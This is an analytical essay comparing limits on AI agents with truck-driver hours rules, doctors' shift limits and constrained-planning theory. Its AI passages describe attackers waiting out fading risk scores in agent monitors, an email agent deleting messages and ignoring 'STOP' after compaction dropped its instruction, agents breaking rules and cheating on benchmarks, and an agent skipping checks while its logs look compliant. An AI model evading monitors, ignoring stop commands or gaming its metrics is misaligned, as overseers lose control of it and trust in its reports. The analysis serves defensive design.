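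Müller and colleagues damped the swings with two extra terms. One rewards the policy for keeping its choices somewhat random, and the other pulls the penalty weight back toward zero at every step. They proved that strong regret over K episodes then grows roughly no faster than K^0.93, so the average violation per episode approaches zero. The guarantee is weak, however, because halving the average violation could take more than 10,000 times as many episodes. Without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid violations entirely in an unknown environment, since it cannot identify an unsafe action before trying it.

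The damped algorithm did better in simulation than its proof guarantees. The researchers generated a small random problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, and made the reward conflict with the limit. They tried six settings for each algorithm, kept the best, and averaged five runs. The standard algorithm kept crossing the limit for as long as they ran it, while the damped one settled on a safe policy. The standard algorithm scored better on weak regret but worse on strong regret. Changing its learning rate made the swings faster or slower but no smaller.

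A five-state problem is much simpler than a language-model agent, but the choice of measure matters for both. A firm that reports its agents' average overspend per session is reporting a kind of weak regret. Averaging may be fine for money, but a session without leaks does not make up for one in which an agent leaks ten files.

Strong regret can also miss individual overruns, because it measures each policy by its expected cost. The purchasing agent that occasionally spends $10,000 but averages $494 has a strong regret of zero against a $500 budget.

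### The 34-hour restart

Fatigue falls between money and leaked files in how far it can be undone, because rest reverses some of it. US truck rules allow for this with a reset. The cap of 70 hours in eight days was originally a rolling window with no reset, equal to about 61 hours a week. A 2003 rule let drivers return the count to zero by taking 34 consecutive hours off duty.

A driver could then work five 14-hour days with ten-hour rests between them, take 34 hours off, and start again. The cycle took 110 hours plus the 34 off, or exactly six days. Seventy hours of work every six days is almost 82 a week, the maximum that FMCSA later calculated. The reset had raised the amount of work allowed under the unchanged 70-hour cap by a third.

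From July 2013, FMCSA's 2011 rule placed two conditions on the 34-hour restart. Drivers could use it only once every 168 hours, and it had to include two periods from 1 to 5 a.m., when people are sleepiest. A day driver who stopped at 19:00 on Friday could still return at 05:00 on Sunday. A night driver who stopped at 06:00 on Saturday would complete 34 hours at 16:00 on Sunday, but had to wait until 05:00 on Monday to complete the second period.

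The once-a-week condition turned the cap into an average. Drivers could still work 81 hours in one week (six days of 13.5 hours), but they then needed extra time off the next week, which lowered the long-run maximum to 70 hours a week.

Congress suspended both conditions on December 16, 2014, according to FMCSA's *Commercial Motor Vehicle Driver Restart Study* (2017), and ordered a comparison of the old and new rules. Researchers followed 235 drivers from 95 carriers for up to five months in 2015, and recorded 3,287 restarts. Cameras captured events such as hard braking and swerving, wrist sensors tracked sleep, and drivers took three-minute reaction tests on a phone. FMCSA's report to Congress compares restarts by the number of nights they contained:

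| | One night | Two nights | More than two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety events per 100 hours of driving | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Lapses per reaction test, working days | 2.97 | 2.90 | 3.08 |
| Hours worked per 24, working days | 10.20 | 10.11 | 9.98 |
| Hours slept per 24, working days | 6.48 | 6.59 | 6.59 |
| Hours slept per 24, during restart | 8.86 | 8.83 | 8.32 |

Safety events were no more frequent after one-night restarts, or among drivers who restarted more than once a week. FMCSA told Congress that it could not show conclusively that the 2013 conditions had a greater net benefit than the older rule. Under a 2017 law, that finding voided the conditions, and in 2019 a second rule titled *Hours of Service of Drivers* removed them from the code.

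The study makes it unlikely that the number of nights in a restart matters much for typical drivers. It is weaker evidence about the small minority who regularly worked close to the maximum, who were the drivers FMCSA had in mind. Drivers in every group averaged about ten hours of work a day, and a benefit to a few people with extreme schedules would hardly change the group averages. Drivers also kept their normal schedules instead of being randomly assigned one, so other differences between them could have hidden an effect.

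### Sleep debt and slow recovery

Drivers slept at least two hours more per day during restarts than on working days, so a restart gives them some recovery. Laboratory experiments suggest that this recovery may be incomplete.

Belenky, Wesensten and colleagues (2003), in *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery*, studied 66 people with commercial driving licences. After three nights with 8 hours in bed, the volunteers spent seven nights with 3, 5, 7 or 9 hours in bed, followed by three more nights with 8. Four times a day, they took a ten-minute test in which they pressed a button as soon as a timer lit up. Any response slower than half a second counted as a lapse.

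| Hours in bed | During the seven days | After three 8-hour nights |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | no change | no change |
| 7 | slower, then steady | no recovery |
| 5 | slower with more lapses, speed then steady | no recovery |
| 3 | worse throughout the week | quick improvement, then stuck below normal |

The volunteers who spent 7 hours in bed slept about 6.3 hours a night, close to the 6.5 hours that drivers in the federal study slept on working days. If drivers respond as these volunteers did, a 34-hour restart resets the legal count to zero but leaves some of the fatigue. But the effect in this group was small. Its reaction speed never differed significantly from the 9-hour group's, and the volunteers had no caffeine, which drivers can use.

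The volunteers were also poor judges of their own condition. Belenky and colleagues found that only the 3-hour group rated itself sleepier during the restricted week. Those ratings returned to normal during recovery, although reactions remained slow.

Van Dongen and colleagues ran a longer experiment with similar results. People who spent four or six hours in bed for 14 nights got steadily worse at every mental task, and by the end, their deficits matched those of people who had gone up to two nights without sleep. Their sleepiness ratings rose at first and then barely changed. Lapses rose almost linearly with the total time awake beyond 15.84 hours a day. At six hours in bed, this excess is about 2.2 hours a day, or 30 hours after two weeks, and an ordinary short night does not reset it.

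The experiments gave conflicting results on whether performance levels off under moderate sleep restriction. Belenky and colleagues saw a plateau within a week, while Van Dongen and colleagues saw none in two weeks. A plateau may be temporary. In *Predicting vigilance vulnerability during 1 and 2 weeks of sleep restriction*, lapses grew more than twice as fast in the second week as in the first for people limited to five hours a night, but not for those limited to six and a half.

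One long sleep does not fully repair the damage either. In *Neurobehavioral dynamics following chronic sleep restriction* (2010), 159 adults spent four hours in bed on each of five nights, then had one recovery night. Even those who spent ten hours in bed that night had some deficits afterwards.

These results count against leaving the decision to tired drivers. FMCSA cited similar research in 2011 when it concluded that drivers often do not notice that their performance has declined. The results also suggest that a weekly count should fall gradually with rest instead of dropping to zero, though that rule would be harder for drivers to follow.

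### Risk scores that can be waited out

A gradually falling count suits fatigue, which sleep reduces, but not signs that someone is attacking an agent, because time alone does not remove the attacker.

*Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that run in a loop. Such an agent is given one goal, then repeatedly finds a task, carries it out and saves what it learned, all without supervision. Each pass is a separate run, and most safeguards start every run with a clean record. But the agent's memory and task list carry over, so an attacker can build on progress from earlier runs after the safeguards have lost the evidence of it.

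The researchers proved that a better model cannot overcome one limit of this kind of check. If everything the check sees during an attack is just as likely to appear during a harmless loop, it will flag both at the same rate, so catching 95 percent of such attacks would mean flagging 95 percent of the harmless loops. Only evidence from outside those runs, such as a record that the system rejected the same task yesterday, can distinguish them.

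Their own system, LoopHarness, keeps a risk score for the whole loop. After each pass, it takes a new risk reading r and updates the score:

score = max(r, γ × previous score).

The agent cannot run a sensitive task while the score is at or above a threshold θ. If γ is 0, old evidence disappears after one pass. If γ is between 0 and 1, the score fades at a fixed rate, and if γ is 1, it never falls.

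A fading score only delays an attacker. Suppose that a suspicious event sets the score to 0.8, θ is 0.5 and γ is 0.7. The score falls to 0.56 after one quiet pass and 0.39 after two, and the sensitive task can then run. For an event that sets the score to ρ, the number of quiet passes an attacker has to wait is

⌊log(ρ/θ) / log(1/γ)⌋ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding down. The wait does not depend on how long the loop runs. With γ at 0.99, it would be 47 passes, which takes less than an hour if the agent completes one a minute.

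LoopHarness lets the score fade at first, but once any pass breaks one of the loop's own rules, it stops the fading by setting γ to 1 for the rest of the loop. Triggers include a forged source, altered memory, and a rejected task that returns without new authorisation. Other suspicious readings still fade, so an attacker who avoids the triggers can still wait for the score to fall. Neither an authorised deletion of any size nor a reviewer's uncertainty raises the score, because otherwise ordinary high-stakes work could lock the agent.

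Wu and colleagues tested the three versions with a warning early in the loop and a sensitive task later. They ran 200 attacks for each combination and counted an attack as successful if the sensitive task ran.

| Quiet passes after the warning | Score resets | Score fades (γ = 0.7) | Score never falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 95.5% | 97.0% | 0% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 97.5% | 0% |

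The results match the formula exactly. The sensitive task was an ordinary benchmark task, so the test shows that the software enforces its rule but not how much harm the rule would prevent.

### A bound for the whole loop

The risk score limits an attacker's opportunities, and a separate counter limits the damage. LoopHarness stops the loop once the agent has taken B irreversible actions that either fail its authorisation rules or come with evidence of an attack. It also uses a second model to look for unauthorised actions that the rules accept. If the agent can take at most m irreversible actions per pass, and the second model catches a pass containing such an action with probability at least δ, then

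expected unauthorised irreversible actions ≤ B + m − 1 + m/δ.

The first part covers violations the rules detect. The count stops the loop at B, but the agent may take up to m − 1 further actions before the system checks. The second part covers violations the rules miss. On average, it takes at most 1/δ passes with such violations before the second model catches one and stops the loop, and each pass may contain up to m actions. With B = 5, m = 2 and δ = 0.5, the bound is 10, however many passes the loop runs.

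The bound assumes that every irreversible action goes through the counter and that δ holds against any attacker. If δ were 0.01, the same loop's bound would be 206. The researchers tried 18 kinds of adaptive attack, and in the worst case the system responded to 51 percent of attempts, or 39 percent when the second model had the same role as the agent. They do not treat these rates as estimates of δ. The bound also covers only one loop. The published algorithm resets the score and counter to zero for each new loop, so a principal who starts 100 loops could see 100 times the damage.

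In the main test, five kinds of attack succeeded 0.1 percent of the time against LoopHarness, compared with 88 to 98 percent against simpler set-ups. LoopHarness also completed 97 percent of matching harmless tasks. The researchers designed each attack to break a rule that a particular component of LoopHarness checks, and removing that component raised the attack's success rate to at least 96 percent. This is good evidence that each component works as intended, but attacks that break none of these rules might succeed much more often.

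A second set of attacks left visible evidence within a single run. Safeguards that reset after every pass let through 2.9 percent of these attacks within 5 passes and 6.2 percent within 10, but the figure was still 6.2 percent after 20. LoopHarness stopped them all. The formula for independent failures predicts that the figure would keep rising. One likely reason it didn't is that a filter with fixed rules blocks the same attack every time, so repeating the attack doesn't help the attacker.

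### The cost of never forgetting

A permanent flag gives attackers another target. In one test where the attacker's only aim was to trigger the flag, none of the LoopHarness runs completed all their tasks, compared with 91 to 100 percent of runs with the simpler set-ups. An attacker who cannot make the agent do anything harmful may still be able to shut it down with a single forged request.

The version that Wu and colleagues tested has no way to clear the flag. They recommend an explicit clearance that requires authentication and applies only to a particular scope. For example, if a forged invoice froze the purchasing agent, the office manager could check the supplier's details and allow orders from that supplier again. The manager should not reset the count of irreversible actions, because an investigation does not undo them.

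This kind of clearance depends on someone examining the evidence. Claude Code users approve more than nine in ten permission prompts. If a manager cleared flags as readily, an attacker would have much the same opening as with a score that fades over time.

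## Conflicts and side effects when limits bind

A permanent flag or an ordinary budget can stop an agent halfway through a job. The timing depends on which of its limits the agent reaches first.

### Redundant and binding limits

A limit is redundant if removing it would not allow anything new. Suppose the architecture firm lets its purchasing agent run at most four sessions a month. Four sessions at $500 come to $2,000, so the monthly cap can never refuse an order that the session cap allows. With a fifth session, the monthly cap matters again. In general, a cap on a long window is redundant if

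(number of short windows that fit in the long one) × (cap per short window) ≤ cap on the long window.

A tight long cap can also make the shorter ones redundant.

| Change to the firm's rules | $200 per order | $500 per session | Monthly cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | needed | needed | needed |
| At most four sessions a month | needed | needed | redundant |
| At most two orders a session | needed | redundant | needed |
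| Monthly cap cut to $150 | redundant | redundant | needed |

A limit that has never blocked an order may still be needed, because the agent may not have reached it yet. Even a cap that is redundant by calculation can be worth keeping, because the calculation is correct only if the other counts work. If a program can restart the session count by sending a new identifier, as it can with AWS's temporal policies, the monthly cap may be the only one that still works.

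Loosening a limit has no effect unless that limit is binding. If the agent has $50 left in its session budget, raising the per-order cap to $300 does not let it buy anything more. Likewise, a 12-hour driving cap would not have helped the truck driver who lost four hours at a slow warehouse, because the 14-hour window closed after nine hours of driving.

### A reserve for stopping safely

Most refused orders leave the firm short of paper, but some tasks are more dangerous half done than not started. Suppose the agent must replace the office's four fire extinguishers. It pays a contractor $100 to take the old ones away, then orders new ones at $120 each. After the third, the session total is $460, and the policy engine refuses the fourth because the total would reach $580. The office is now one extinguisher short, although the engine applied its rule correctly. If the agent had already spent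 $300 on paper in that session, the office would have no extinguishers at all.

To prevent this, the engine has to consider the cost of stopping safely after a step as well as the cost of the step. Write b for the remaining budget, x for the price of the next step, and R for the cost of the cheapest way to reach a safe stopping point afterwards. The step may go ahead only if

x + R ≤ b.

After the step, the agent has b − x left, which is at least R and therefore enough to stop safely. The same is true after every later step, so the agent can always stop safely unless an estimate of R is too low.

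Under this rule, the engine blocks the first step. Removing the old extinguishers costs $100 and commits the firm to another $480, and the $580 total exceeds the $500 budget. The agent has to ask the office manager before anyone removes an extinguisher. It could also buy the new extinguishers first. R would then stay at zero because the old ones are still on the wall, so the agent could spend $480 in one session and pay for the collection in the next.

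The agent needs a reserve in every budget that the closing steps use, including tool calls and time. An agent with $200 left still cannot place an order if it has no tool calls left. Two tasks cannot rely on the same reserve, so the software has to set aside a separate one when each task begins. Only closing steps should be able to use the reserve, since otherwise it just raises the cap.

Truck drivers need to keep enough time in reserve to reach safe parking. Suppose a driver is 13 hours and 15 minutes into the 14-hour window and reaches a rest area with free spaces. The next one is 50 minutes ahead. The driver has to stop now and give up 45 minutes of driving, because carrying on would mean either driving illegally for the last five minutes or parking somewhere unsafe, such as the shoulder. If the next rest area might be full, the driver needs enough time to reach the one after it.

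US medical residents may work up to four hours beyond a 24-hour shift, an explicit reserve that *Development of the individualised Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety* describes as time to transfer care safely. Hospitals may not give residents new patients during those extra hours. Residents may also stay longer for a sick patient if they document the reason. According to *ACGME Clinical and Educational Work Hour Standards*, a statement by emergency-medicine educators, the paperwork often makes this exception feel like a punishment. The educators also worry that monitoring hours encourages a "clock punching" mentality.

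### Haviv's example

A spending cap is easy to apply midway through a task because the amount already spent is known. A limit on expected harm is harder to apply because it also covers outcomes that could have happened but didn't. In ordinary planning problems, a plan that is best from the start is still best from any point it leads to. Many planning algorithms depend on this property, called Bellman's principle of optimality. Moshe Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) gives an example with a limit on expected harm in which the principle fails.

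*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) gives an example in which a process starts at a point with no decision to make. With equal probability, it then either takes a route with no reward or reaches a midpoint where the decision-maker chooses between two options. On average, the process may spend at most 12.5 percent of its time in bad states.

| Route | Time in bad states | Reward per step |
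|---|---|---|
| No choice (half the time) | 20% | $0 |
| Midpoint, cautious option | 5% | $10 |
| Midpoint, risky option | 10% | $20 |

Measured from the start, the cautious option averages 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5% = 12.5%, which just meets the limit. The risky option averages 15%, so only the cautious option is acceptable. But an agent that starts at the midpoint with the same 12.5% limit would choose the risky option, which is within the limit at 10% and gives twice the reward.

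This matters for any agent that revises its plan as it goes. If it recalculates at the midpoint using the original limit, it will choose the risky option whenever it reaches that point, and the overall average will be 15 percent. That breaks the limit, even though each plan complied with it when the agent made the plan.

Chong and colleagues solve this by carrying forward only what remains of the limit. If c is the limit at the midpoint, then 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × c = 12.5%, so c is 5% and only the cautious option qualifies. They acknowledge the objection that the bad route's risk still rules out the higher-reward option at the midpoint, even though the decision-maker knows by then that the bad route can no longer happen. The adjustment can also loosen the limit far too much. If the process reached the midpoint only 10% of the time and the other route were harmless, c would be 12.5% / 0.1, or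 125%, which would rule out nothing.

Misra, Wisniewski and Kallesøe (2023) argue in *On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning* that safety guarantees should not change with past outcomes. Their method applies the full limit at each point and chooses the risky option at the midpoint. This makes the plan consistent, but the overall risk from the start is 15 percent by the arithmetic above, which exceeds the original limit.

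Haviv suggested limiting what happens in each run instead of the average across runs. This avoids the inconsistency, but no plan could keep every run in this example below 12.5 percent, because half the runs take the 20 percent route whatever the decision-maker does. Chong and colleagues conclude that limits should cover only what the decision-maker controls.

The right choice depends on whom the limit protects. A firm that runs thousands of sessions and cares about total incidents should hold its agent to the remaining 5 percent. A client whose files are at risk in one session has little reason to care about routes the session did not take.

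### Electronic logs and unsafe driving

When a limit binds, people may also compensate in ways that nobody measures, an effect called displacement. The best evidence comes from electronic logging devices (ELDs), which connect to a truck's engine to record driving time automatically and are harder to falsify than paper logs. The US government required nearly all trucks to have one from December 18, 2017, and began strict enforcement on April 1, 2018. It had estimated that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

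Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring*, tested whether it did. According to a summary by the University of Arkansas, they analysed four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. They compared changes at small carriers, most of which had waited for the mandate, with changes at a control group of eight large carriers that had installed the devices years before. This design, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that changed both groups equally.

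Single-truck carriers had 43 percent fewer hours-of-service violations after the mandate, but 26 percent more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely. Crashes at small carriers did not fall relative to those at large carriers, and may have risen.

*Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, the researchers' earlier article in MHL News, gives the raw figures. Inspectors found intentional hours violations in 10.6 percent of inspections of independent owner-operators before the mandate and 6.0 percent under strict enforcement. Between roughly the same months of 2017 and 2018, owner-operators' unsafe-driving violations rose from 248 to 356 a week, and their crashes rose by 11.6 percent. At large carriers, unsafe-driving violations rose by only 6.5 percent and crashes fell slightly. Growth in freight or in the number of small carriers may explain part of the raw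 increase, and the researchers adjusted for both.

They explain that most of these drivers are paid by output, often by the mile. The driver delayed at the warehouse drove for nine hours instead of 11. At 60 miles an hour and an illustrative 60 cents a mile, that meant 120 fewer miles and $72 less pay. With a paper log, the driver could have driven the extra two hours and left them out of the log. With an ELD, the driver could earn the $72 only by covering 660 miles in nine hours, at 73 miles an hour. Hourly pay that included waiting time would remove the incentive to speed.

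Small carriers also have less protection from delays. A large carrier can leave spare trailers at a customer's site, so its drivers swap trailers instead of waiting for workers to load one. Karen Levy, who wrote a book about electronic logging devices, told Truckers News that many drivers see waiting time and low pay as the industry's real problems (*New book considers the impact of electronic logging devices on drivers*).

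### Evidence against displacement

An earlier federal study, FMCSA's *Evaluating the Potential Safety Benefits of Electronic Hours-of-Service Recorders* (2014), found that trucks with electronic recorders had 11.7 percent fewer crashes per mile and 53 percent fewer driving-hours violations than trucks without them, after adjusting for year, carrier, type of haul and other safety equipment. The study used records of 82,943 crashes over 15.6 billion miles at 11 carriers.

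These results conflict less than they appear to. The federal sample consisted mostly of large fleets, which had chosen to install recorders before the mandate and may have managed their drivers more carefully in other ways. The study also found no significant difference in the crashes that Scott and colleagues counted, the more serious ones that carriers must report to the government, although it had too few of them for a reliable test.

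The finding on speeding has also drawn criticism. Steve Bryan, head of the data firm Vigillo, told the trade magazine CCJ that speeding violations fell dramatically industry-wide in the eight months after strict enforcement began, compared with the previous eight. He credits telematics systems, which carriers often buy together with ELDs and which let managers see how fast a truck is going. But his comparison covers different seasons, has no control group and does not separate small carriers from large ones. Speeding could have fallen overall while rising among one-truck businesses, where the driver and the manager are often the same person.

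There is strong evidence that the mandate reduced hours violations. There is also reasonably good evidence that unsafe driving rose at the smallest carriers, though something else that affected only them in 2018 could explain part of the increase. There is little sign that the mandate made those carriers safer.

Developers may train or select agents for the number of tasks they complete. If a firm capped its purchasing agent's tool calls per session and judged it by completed orders, an agent that skipped checking the supplier's price would look better than one that checked. The log would still show full compliance with the cap. To detect the skipped checks, the firm would need to measure something it did not cap, such as the share of orders with a wrong price.

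### Shorter shifts and more handovers

Limits on doctors' shifts send tired doctors home, but as a side effect, colleagues who know less about the patients have to take over. Two large trials tested whether this trade-off is worthwhile by randomly assigning US training programmes to either the standard rules or flexible ones that waived the limits on shift length and the minimum time off between shifts. Both groups kept the limit of 80 hours a week on average.

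The FIRST trial, which Bilimoria and colleagues reported in 2016, covered 117 surgical programmes and 138,691 patients. Within 30 days, 9.1 percent of patients under flexible rules and 9.0 percent under standard rules had died or had a serious complication. But the standard rules caused more interruptions. Under them, 13 percent of residents reported leaving during an operation, compared with 7 percent under flexible rules, and 46 percent reported handing over a patient with an active problem, compared with 32 percent.

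The iCOMPARE trial covered 63 internal medicine programmes. Silber and colleagues reported in 2019 that the share of patients who died within 30 days went from 12.6 to 12.5 percent under flexible rules, and from 12.7 to 12.2 percent under standard ones. The difference was within the one-percentage-point margin the researchers had set in advance.

So patients were not noticeably worse off with longer shifts or better off with shorter ones, though laboratory research might have suggested otherwise. *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety* describes a meta-analysis of 60 studies in which residents' test performance fell by 1.5 standard deviations, a large effect, after less than 30 hours awake. The same article warns against equating errors without consequences with actual harm. Results on the residents themselves are also mixed. *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during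 their residency* reports that one randomised trial found fewer lapses of attention with shorter shifts, while several others found no difference in sleepiness or fatigue.

One explanation is that the extra handovers cause about as many mistakes as the reduced fatigue prevents. Another is that senior doctors and nurses catch most mistakes of either kind. The trials cannot distinguish between these explanations, but there is separate evidence that poor handovers cause harm. In 2014, Starmer and colleagues reported on I-PASS, a programme that taught residents at nine children's hospitals a standard format for handovers. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable injuries from 4.7 to 3.3. The study had no simultaneous control group, so other improvements may have contributed.

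### Instructions lost in a summary

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Agent sessions often outgrow this limit, and software then replaces the history with a short summary, a process called context compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that anything the summary leaves out no longer reaches the model for the rest of the session. When this technical limit binds, the lost text may include the safety rules.

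This seems to have happened to Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, in February 2026. She connected OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to her email. According to the programmer Willison, who quoted her posts on his weblog, she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent "lost my original instruction". Screenshots show it still running commands after she had sent "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records that she had to shut it down from the computer it was running on.

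Yue herself attributed the agent's behavior to compaction. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had also deleted all the instructions to "be proactive" she could find and thought she might have missed one. Compaction would explain why the agent started deleting emails, but not why it ignored her later messages.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation with a similar task. They asked an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b to review an inbox and not to act until told. It deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, a message such as "continue" led it to delete emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. Repeating the instruction in the next message reduced the number of sessions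 with unapproved deletions to 13.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) found the same pattern in seven models from different developers. Each model first received a rule, such as a ban on purchases above $100, and later a request that would break it. No model broke the rule while it was in view. After one compaction, the models broke their rules in 30 percent of runs, and the rate for the spending rule was 43 percent. For a subset of models, an independent judge checked whether each summary still contained the rule. These models broke the rule in 38 percent of runs where the summary omitted it and in none where the summary kept it.

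Rule-breaking depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which agent read it. The model GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7 percent of runs when it read its own summaries and in 53 percent when it read summaries by DeepSeek-V4. Summarizing affected compliance with arbitrary company rules the most, because models tend to refuse things like revealing a customer's social security number even without a rule. Chen used very short summaries, though. With a limit of 300 words instead of 15, the summaries kept 88 percent of the rules.

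### Which rules disappear

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied longer and more realistic work in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. Their agents spent hours rebuilding existing programs from scratch under three rules against cheating, including a ban on internet access. The first summary left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth left out 1.93, even though the models were told to keep constraints in their summaries. Claude Opus 4.6 left out about half a rule per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73.

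About 36 percent of the rules remained after ten summaries. Only about 3 percent would have remained if each summary had the same independent chance of losing a rule. Variation between models probably explains much of the difference, since some keep most rules through many summaries while others lose nearly all of them early.

The loss did not show up in the agents' scores. For the two models with the largest context windows, compacting more often made no measurable difference to how well they did the task. Compaction also did not explain the cheating in this experiment, which began before the first compaction.

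Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries kept 81 percent of them, but the losses were uneven.

| Type of instruction | Lost at the next compaction |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

An agent can often work out what it is building from its own files, but a rule about what to leave alone may exist only in the conversation. Wang and colleagues found a much lower survival rate, averaging 17 percent, but they used mostly smaller models and inserted the constraints into long, unrelated histories. The real sessions are probably a better guide to current products, though a loss of more than a third is still high for a rule such as "don't delete anything".

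Handing work to another agent creates similar problems. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) identifies several ways a firm stop can weaken. For instance, a shorter note can turn it into a caveat, or an agent can pass an unresolved approval to the next one. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) measures how much knowledge, rather than how many rules, is lost. In one set-up, a single agent explored simulated worlds over eight lives with its full history. In the other, eight agents had one life each and left a 300-character note for the next. The chain finished only as far along as the single agent was after about four lives. The notes lost between 19 and 48 percent of what a model gained from its history.

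### Keeping rules out of the summary

The simplest protection is to store rules where compaction cannot remove them. When Chen put the same rules in the system message, the standing instructions that many products preserve, compaction caused no extra violations. Copying the rules back in after each compaction also reduced violations to zero. This added about 47 tokens, and the agents still completed 99 percent of permitted actions. Wang and colleagues used a small model to collect constraints from the user's messages into a separate list. The list included over 90 percent of them, and agents that received it chose the compliant answer at least 93 percent of the time.

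A rule in the text can still fail, as it did in the 13 inbox sessions where the user repeated it. The purchasing agent's $200 cap is safer because the policy engine enforces it without relying on the summary. Yue's instruction could have worked the same way if the delete tool had required her approval.

Rules that exist only in conversation also make short sessions riskier. If the firm's $500 session cap splits a $1,500 job into three sessions, and each new session starts from a summary of the last, the job includes two handovers. Such a rule would have only a 40 percent chance of reaching the third session if losses are independent and occur at the rate for "don't touch" instructions in real coding sessions. A tighter cap would reduce the money at risk in each session but add handovers.

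## Evasion by splitting, relabelling and changing identity

A purchasing agent with a $500 cap per session might spend $1,500 on one job over three sessions. This is legitimate if the office manager approved each session, but it is evasion if an employee kept restarting the agent to get round the cap. The log could look the same in both cases, with every entry accurate. Truck drivers, seafarers and hospital doctors also exceed limits on their working hours without tampering with any recording device, and agents can exceed their limits in similar ways.

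### Splitting

A threshold applies to one item at a time, so splitting an item can avoid the threshold. For instance, US banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers try to avoid the report by making several smaller deposits. Banks must therefore add together a customer's cash deposits on the same business day. Splitting a deposit to avoid the report is also a crime, even if the money was obtained legally.

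The architecture firm's $200 cap would block an order for a $540 printer. If the supplier billed it as three orders of $180, each would pass that cap, but the third would exceed the $500 session budget and be blocked. Splitting the price into smaller parts would not help, because they would still add up to $540. For the same reason, the attacker in Mohammadi's simulation gained nothing by dividing a transfer into smaller orders once the fleet shared a budget.

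A budget gives less protection when the threshold is meant to trigger a review. Suppose the office manager had to approve every order above $100. A $380 printer billed in four parts of $95 would never need approval, and the total would fit within the session budget. To prevent this, the policy engine could add up all orders to one supplier over seven days and compare the total with the threshold. The second part would bring the total to $190 and prompt a request for approval. But two legitimate $60 coffee orders to one supplier in the same week would also prompt a request, and reviewers become less careful as requests pile up.

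### Personal conveyance

Adding up orders works only if every order counts toward the total. In trucking, one way to evade the driving limits is to classify driving under a category they don't cover.

US truck drivers may use their trucks for personal errands while off duty, such as getting food or going home from a terminal, which is called personal conveyance. The rules set no maximum time or distance for it, but drivers may not use it to move a load closer to its destination after their hours run out. The electronic logging device can record the trip accurately, but the driver supplies the reason for it.

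Suppose a driver has used all 11 driving hours, drives two more hours along the route but logs them as personal conveyance, and then sleeps. Personal conveyance counts as off-duty time, so those two hours also count toward the required rest.

| | Hours in the log | Actual hours |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 11 | 13 |
| Rest before the next shift | 10 | 8 |

The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance (CVSA), an association of truck inspectors, collected data on this practice in more than 41,000 roadside inspections. According to Transport Topics' *CVSA to Urge FMCSA to Limit Truck Driver Conveyance Time*, 38 percent of the drivers who had recorded personal conveyance had used it improperly. CDLLife's *CVSA calls for a maximum limit on use of personal conveyance* dates the data to 2023 and lists typical abuses. Some drivers switched to personal conveyance just before breaking the 11-hour or 14-hour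 rule. Others used it for up to ten hours between dropping off one load and collecting the next.

Some of the misuse probably comes from confusion. CVSA has acknowledged that drivers sometimes make false entries because they misunderstand the rules and exemptions, according to Transport Topics' *CVSA Will Target ELD Tampering in May Roadcheck*. But CVSA classed 61 percent of the 3,041 violations inspectors recorded between June 2021 and January 2022 as attempts to hide hours violations, according to Land Line's *CVSA’s personal conveyance petition lacks data, FMCSA says*. Inspectors cited 58,382 false records of all kinds in 2025.

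CVSA has asked for a limit on personal conveyance since 2018. FMCSA turned down its first petition in 2020 and its second in a 2022 letter (FMCSA, 2022). The agency said inspectors were already enforcing the rule and it would need data on how often misuse leads to dangerous events. CVSA has since reported that companies whose drivers misuse personal conveyance are four times as likely to have a crash. Misuse is therefore a useful warning sign, but such companies may be unsafe in other ways too, so the figure does not show how many crashes a limit would prevent.

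Dills (2025), in *CVSA to petition FMCSA to limit 'personal conveyance' use*, describes proposals to cap personal conveyance at two hours a day and to stop counting it as off-duty time. The cap alone would not affect the driver in the example, who used exactly two hours, but the change of category would, because the ten hours of rest could then begin only after the truck had stopped.

CVSA also wants to bar drivers who have run out of hours from using personal conveyance to look for parking. That would remove a common excuse, but some drivers really can't park where they are. In *Costs and Consequences of Truck Driver Detention* (2024), by the trucking research institute ATRI, drivers reported that on average half of customers' sites do not let them park while they wait to load or unload. A driver whose hours run out at such a site has to break either the hours limit or the site's parking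 ban, unless the law provides some kind of reserve.

### Unpaid work logged as rest

Drivers can also hide work by logging it as off duty. This keeps the hours out of the weekly total, though it does not extend the 14-hour window, which keeps running during short breaks. *Safe rates and unpaid labour* (Kudo and Belzer, 2019) points out that an electronic device does not prevent these false entries. The device can detect that a truck has moved, but not that the driver of a parked truck is unloading it.

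More than half of US long-haul drivers earn nothing for work other than driving, so recording that work uses up their legal hours for no pay. In slides on a 2010 federal survey, Michael Belzer estimates that the average long-haul driver works about 60 hours a week, 10.5 of them unpaid, and that drivers log the unpaid time as off duty. If they log all of it that way, they record 49.5 hours of work in an average week. A driver who hid the same amount of work could reach the 60-hour limit on paper after working 70.5 hours.

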